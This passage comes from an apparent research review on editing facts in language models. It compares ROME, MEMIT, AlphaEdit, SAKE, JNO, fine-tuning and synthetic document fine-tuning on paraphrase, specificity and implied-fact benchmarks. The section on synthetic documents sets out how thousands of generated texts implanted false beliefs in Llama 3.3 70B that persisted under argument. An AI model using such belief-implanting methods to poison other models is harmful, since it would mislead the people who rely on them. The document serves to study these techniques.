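The paraphrases don't produce this result on their own. In an ablation, Scialanga and colleagues used the same prompts but only added the difference between the two means, and the paraphrase score fell to 35.5% on GPT-2 XL and 40.7% on Llama. Even with a hundred examples, this version generalised much worse than ROME, which writes at a single averaged key.

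SAKE's edits were also much harder to undo by prompting. When a prompt hinted that the old answer was right, the edited GPT-2 XL still gave the new answer 98.7% of the time with SAKE and 14.0% with ROME. Writing the new fact in the prompt did best on RippleEdits, but with the same kind of hint, the model gave the new answer only 3.3% of the time.

### Fine-tuning on prefixed statements

In the ROME paper's comparison, plain fine-tuning reached most paraphrases but damaged neighbouring facts. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, still used fine-tuning but changed the training data. For every edit, they added 15 copies of the edit sentence, each preceded by a few random words generated by the model, and 20 unedited facts about other subjects. They also trained on the tokens of the new object rather than the whole sentence.

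They made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J at once by training on 360,000 short texts, using LoRA to reduce the compute needed. The table shows how each addition changed the percentage scores. Success again means only that the right object is more probable than the wrong one.

| Training data | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit sentences only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
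| With 15 prefixed copies | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| With 20 other facts as well | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The prefixed copies account for nearly all of the rise in generalisation, and the other facts for nearly all of the rise in specificity. But the copies are only pseudo-paraphrases, as Gangadhar and Stratos call them, because the statement itself never changes. The prefixes are the same kind of text that ROME and MEMIT put in front of the subject when they compute a key and a value. CounterFact's paraphrases often open with an unrelated sentence too, so they are an easy test for a model trained on prefixed copies.

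With one edit at a time on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored higher than fine-tuning on CounterFact paraphrases (96.4% against 87.3%) and neighbours, but fine-tuning did better on zsRE paraphrases, with 99.9% against ROME's 88.1%.

The 10,000 edits badly damaged the model's prose. A fluency score that penalises repetition fell from 622 to 352, while MEMIT kept it at 620. Adding some Wikipedia text to the training brought the fluency score back to 609 and lowered the overall edit score by less than two points.

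### How many rewordings does a fact need in training?

The most controlled evidence comes from models trained from scratch on invented people. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 such people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained a small GPT-2 on the biographies until it could recite them, fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. They varied only the number and variety of the biographies between runs, keeping the model, training settings and facts the same.

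| Biographies per person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, same order of sentences | 41 |
| One wording, five orders of sentences | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

Repeating the single biographies did not make up for their lack of variety. The model had trained on them hundreds of times, and a larger model that trained on them 1,350 times did no better. Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording, which suggests that varying the words between a name and a fact matters most.

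To see where the model had stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on its activations at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, a classifier that read the activation soon after the name almost never identified the employer. The employer became readable only just before the sentence that stated it. The model had apparently learned to infer the employer from the facts that came earlier, such as the birth date and university. Accuracy was higher for the birth date than for the other facts, at 33%, because its sentence always came straight after the name. When the model had seen five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, classifiers could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

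ROME, which edits at one key, assumes that a model recalls facts at the subject's name. In these experiments, that was true only of facts that appeared in varied text during training. An edit writes the fact at the name by design, so it may get the model to recall the fact there with less work than ordinary training, which needs several rewordings.

Some new facts may not need five rewordings. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people improved the answers about people who had only one. The model was therefore partly learning how to attach facts to names in general, which a large pretrained model has presumably learned already. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) supports this. Qwen2.5-1.5B first memorised 100 facts per relation and was then trained on a sample of those facts with one or ten different prompts. It could then answer unseen prompts about facts outside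 the sample, and it generalised better than with memorisation alone.

Recent experiments often use far more text than five versions. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 very short documents for each invented entity in each language. That number was chosen to imitate real text, not because five had failed.

Paraphrases do not always help. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text improved models for about 20 exposures before they began to overfit. Paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. They slightly hurt models with 1 billion. Large training batches prevented the overfitting, and repetition then did almost as well as paraphrasing on questions that required inference.

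O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an edit in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, invented facts one at a time, for example that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated a single statement in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. The model then had to use the fact to answer test questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

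Each answer was graded leniently, for stating the relevant fact, and strictly, for reaching the right conclusion. After training on a repeated statement, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy, so the model could often recite a fact that it failed to apply. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 or 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as long didn't help the model apply the fact. Training on 24 varied prompts that only restated the fact, without working out its consequences, narrowed the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. An editor may therefore not need to list a fact's implications in advance, at least when they follow as directly as these do.

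Reversed statements are an exception. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" did not learn "B is A". Scialanga and colleagues also note that their collections of prompts do not cover reversed relations.

Varied training text also helped the model retain earlier facts as it learned later ones. After training on 20 facts in succession, the model gave strictly correct answers to 46% of questions about the earlier facts when all the training had used varied examples, and to 1% when it had used repeated statements. This difference depended on the text used for the later facts, not the text used for the fact being tested. O'Neill and colleagues point out that repeated statements also produced larger weight changes, which could explain part of the difference. Even with varied training, the model's average score on a set of unrelated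 problems fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### Thousands of documents for one false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning does much more than reword a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

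The tests go well beyond paraphrases. The model had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for bakery kitchens, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one. Models trained on the documents mostly used the false fact in all three tasks. AlphaEdit, the weight editor in the comparison, performed poorly on all of them.

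A carefully written system prompt also did well on these tasks, but the prompted models often gave up the false fact when a second model argued against it for four turns. The trained models usually defended it. Training was less successful with false facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Each false fact came with several paragraphs of background, which Slocum and colleagues had to split into single claims with a subject and an object. Some of these claims were still long, such as one about the margin of a vote on abortion in Kansas. Slocum and colleagues note that the editor then links the new fact to the whole phrase instead of the subject alone. The result shows that this kind of editor is unsuited to complicated stories, but it is weaker evidence about simple edits, such as one that moves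 the Space Needle to Paris.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the amount of text. With 500 or 2,000 documents the model mostly kept the true belief, and the false one typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. Each model saw every document once, so more documents also meant longer training. In a separate experiment, they kept the number of training steps constant and repeated a smaller collection. This worked about as well for the more plausible facts, but for one of the least plausible, belief measured with open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000. Much of the apparent need for thousands of documents therefore comes from the need for more training steps.

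Document variety had a clearer effect on implied facts. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the same background text. This made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the false fact, but the model used the fact much less in tasks and estimates that depended on it indirectly. A test that used only paraphrased questions would not have shown this difference.

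The main side effect was that the model mentioned the false fact where it was irrelevant. After training on documents about a drug for a neurological disease, it might mention the drug in reply to a general question about careers in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did putting a fixed marker before every synthetic document and leaving the marker out of the loss, which taught the model to associate the subject matter with the marker.

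*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact for its standard version of this method. It also tests a variant that trains the model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated in the prompt. This variant produced firmer beliefs than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned them more easily in long arguments than it did after the standard training.

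### More samples, or more weights?

Methods that learn from many sentences usually use more varied text than ROME and change many matrices across the network, whereas ROME changes one. A comparison can separate the effects of these two differences only if it holds one of them constant.

Gangadhar and Stratos come close to doing both for paraphrases. They repeated the 10,000 CounterFact edits while training only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, which are among the layers that MEMIT edits. Adding the prefixed copies raised the paraphrase score from 61.2% to 98.6%, an even larger improvement than with LoRA in all layers. With the full data, the three layers scored 96.8% on paraphrases and 80.2% on neighbours, compared with 93.6% and 72.0% for the whole network. Changing more layers therefore didn't help, and nearly all the improvement came from the added texts. The comparison between layers is imperfect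 because the three-layer version did not use LoRA. On GPT-2 XL, training all the weights directly instead of through LoRA improved the paraphrase score by about five points.

A very small test in *User as Engram* (2026) also changed only the samples. When its editor stored a fact under one phrasing, the model correctly answered half of 20 reworded questions. Storing the fact under all five phrasings of each question raised this to 100%, but the test used those same phrasings, so this result shows only that the store can hold them.

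The experiments by O'Neill and colleagues are the most informative about implied facts. They found that varied examples narrowed the gap between reciting a fact and applying it, both when they used LoRA and when they trained every weight. Slocum and colleagues also kept the trainable weights the same in their experiment on document variety. Both studies support the view that varied text helps a model use a fact, though neither shows how few weights would be enough.

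Slocum and colleagues tested that partly by reducing the rank of their adapter from 64 to 1. The smaller adapter did much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted the beliefs strongly after ten, so a low rank mainly slows learning. A rank-one adapter is still a much larger change than a ROME edit, because LoRA normally adds a rank-one update to matrices in many layers.

They also entered many different versions of each claim into AlphaEdit as edits, but this brought no consistent improvement. Together with MEMIT's failure to benefit from ten implications, this suggests that existing key-based editors can't make much use of varied sentences.

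*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* reports more favourable results. All editors received the same related facts for each edit, some that should change and some that should not, and made 839 edits from RippleEdits in batches of ten. The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaMA3-8B. The paper's own method, JNO, searches for the values of all the related facts together. It keeps the values of facts with similar keys close to each other, and restricts changes at keys that resemble those of facts it should protect.

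| Editor | Logical generalisation | Other names | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 58.3 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 62.5 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

JNO rejects about 4% of the edits as too risky, but it still outperformed the others when it applied them all. With equal samples, how an editor combines them changed scores by up to 18 points on implied facts and up to 36 points on facts that should have stayed the same.

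The related facts may have helped even ROME. On GPT-J, it scored 52.6% on logical generalisation here, compared with 5.5% on the popular edits in the original RippleEdits experiment, where it received only the edit itself. The two experiments select and score questions differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the related facts alone. The related facts and the test questions also both come from logical rules, so some of the improvement may come from editing the tested facts directly. *JNO* also found that edits spread more readily to facts whose parameters had moved together in pretraining, and *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes predicting this spread from the similarity of two facts' gradients. If so, how far an edit spreads depends partly on the model, regardless of what the editor samples.

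None of these experiments trains only the MLP matrix that ROME edits on thousands of varied documents and then tests the model on implied facts, such as bakery budgets. If such a model did as well as one with an adapter throughout the network, the advantage on implied facts would come from the text. If it could only repeat the false temperature, training the other layers would be necessary, perhaps because the model uses the fact at a late step in its reasoning, after the computation has passed the edited layer.
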